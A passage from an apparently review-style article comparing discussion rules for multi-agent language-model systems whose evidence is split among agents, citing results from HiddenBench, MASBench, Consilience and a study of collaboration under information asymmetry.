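The discussions failed because the agents repeated what everyone already knew and agreed too soon. Larger groups did worse. Discussion added 35 points to accuracy in groups of three and less than 1 point in groups of seven. To find out whether the problem lay in sharing facts or in using them, Li, Naito and Shirado changed the rules of the discussion on 18 tasks:

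| Rule | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Free discussion, with one agent summarising each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| One or two facts and one doubt about the leading answer | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent reveals everything in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could reason well enough once they had the facts, but they had no reason to mention facts that nobody had asked for.

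A sparse network would make this worse. In a ring of six agents, a fact takes three rounds to reach the agent on the opposite side, and gets there only if the agents in between repeat it. Li, Du and colleagues saw a mild version of this when only one other agent could read the stronger agent's output. The stronger agent's knowledge took two rounds to reach the rest, and more of it was lost on the way.

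### Splitting the evidence or the work

Together, the two sets of results suggest that restricting what agents read tends to help, or at least to save money without harm, when they all have the same evidence and might copy one another. A peer's answer is then mostly another attempt at the same problem, and a vote already makes use of it. Restriction tends to hurt when each agent has evidence that the others lack, because a peer's message may contain a fact that settles the question, and counting votes can't recover that fact.

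The third rule in the table limits each agent to one or two facts at a time, yet it raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 80%. Unlike free discussion, the rule also required agents to share facts and question the leading answer. Revealing everything still gave higher accuracy, by 13 points for GPT-4.1 and 26 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the limit itself probably lowered accuracy.

*MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) reports something similar. The benchmark splits the evidence between agents in three kinds of task: two agents answer a question from separate documents, five find a meeting time without revealing their full calendars, and four to eight collect resources on a map that each sees only part of.

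On the questions, they compared free conversation with a format in which every message had to be a request, a piece of evidence or a final answer. The format cut the text that agents sent each other by 45% to 73%, and scores rose with all five models. Qwen-Plus, the best of them, went from 55.8 to 59.2 out of 100. In one question, the agents had to say which of two writers had won more awards. One agent's documents listed three awards for the first writer, and the other agent's listed four for the second. In free conversation, the first agent assumed the second writer had no awards because it saw none in its documents, and it gave the wrong answer before its partner spoke. The format required it to ask a question first, and its partner told it about the second writer's awards.

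On the map, agents that first decided whether a message was necessary, and then whom to send it to, scored 2 to 7 points higher and sent about a third less text than agents that wrote to a random teammate. These restrictions removed padding and badly addressed messages rather than facts that a teammate needed. Agents did worse when a message lost detail. For example, one agent heard that a warehouse had room for sand and tried to unload there, although its own newer observation showed that this space was full.

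Sending fewer messages can also increase the total amount of text that agents generate. When GPT-5-nano agents chose their recipients, the text they sent fell from about 5,900 to 3,900 tokens per game. But they generated so much text deciding whether and where to send messages that the total rose from about 8,700 to 10,000 tokens.

*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) reports the result that fits the condition least well. Its system decides after each message which agent should speak next and whether that agent should challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or offer new evidence. On HiddenBench tasks, the best version averaged 83% across 12 models, compared with 26% when the agents took turns. Agents that had all the facts from the start averaged about 70%, though they should have done best if spreading evidence among agents is harmful.

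The comparison is uneven, however. The agents with all the facts voted without discussion, while the controlled groups had several rounds to think. The controller could also try out each possible next step and see how the agents' beliefs changed before choosing one. The two sets of scores may not cover the same tasks either, since the controlled groups' scores are all multiples of 1/45, while the baselines, taken from earlier work, fit the full set of 65 tasks. The result shows that a well-run exchange can make up for split evidence, but it doesn't show that splitting the evidence helps. A fairer test, which has yet to be run, would give the agents all the facts and the same controlled discussion.

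A high success rate can also be misleading when agents can't communicate. In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025), Peng, Ma and colleagues gave two agents different clues about which objects belong in which bins. Some agents that couldn't communicate still solved more than 81% of the puzzles by memorising which moves usually work and guessing the rest, but they broke the rules more often. In the strongest configuration of Llama 3.1, agents that could both ask questions and volunteer information did best. When people played with the agents, games took about as many steps with silent partners as with talkative ones, but people found the silent partners more confusing.

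These cases suggest that agents with different evidence need one another's facts, but don't need to know one another's opinions until those facts have been shared. The rule that did best on HiddenBench had every agent disclose its information before the discussion began. A designer could also hide each agent's preferred answer until all the facts have been shared, which would keep the votes more independent without losing evidence. None of these experiments tested that combination directly.
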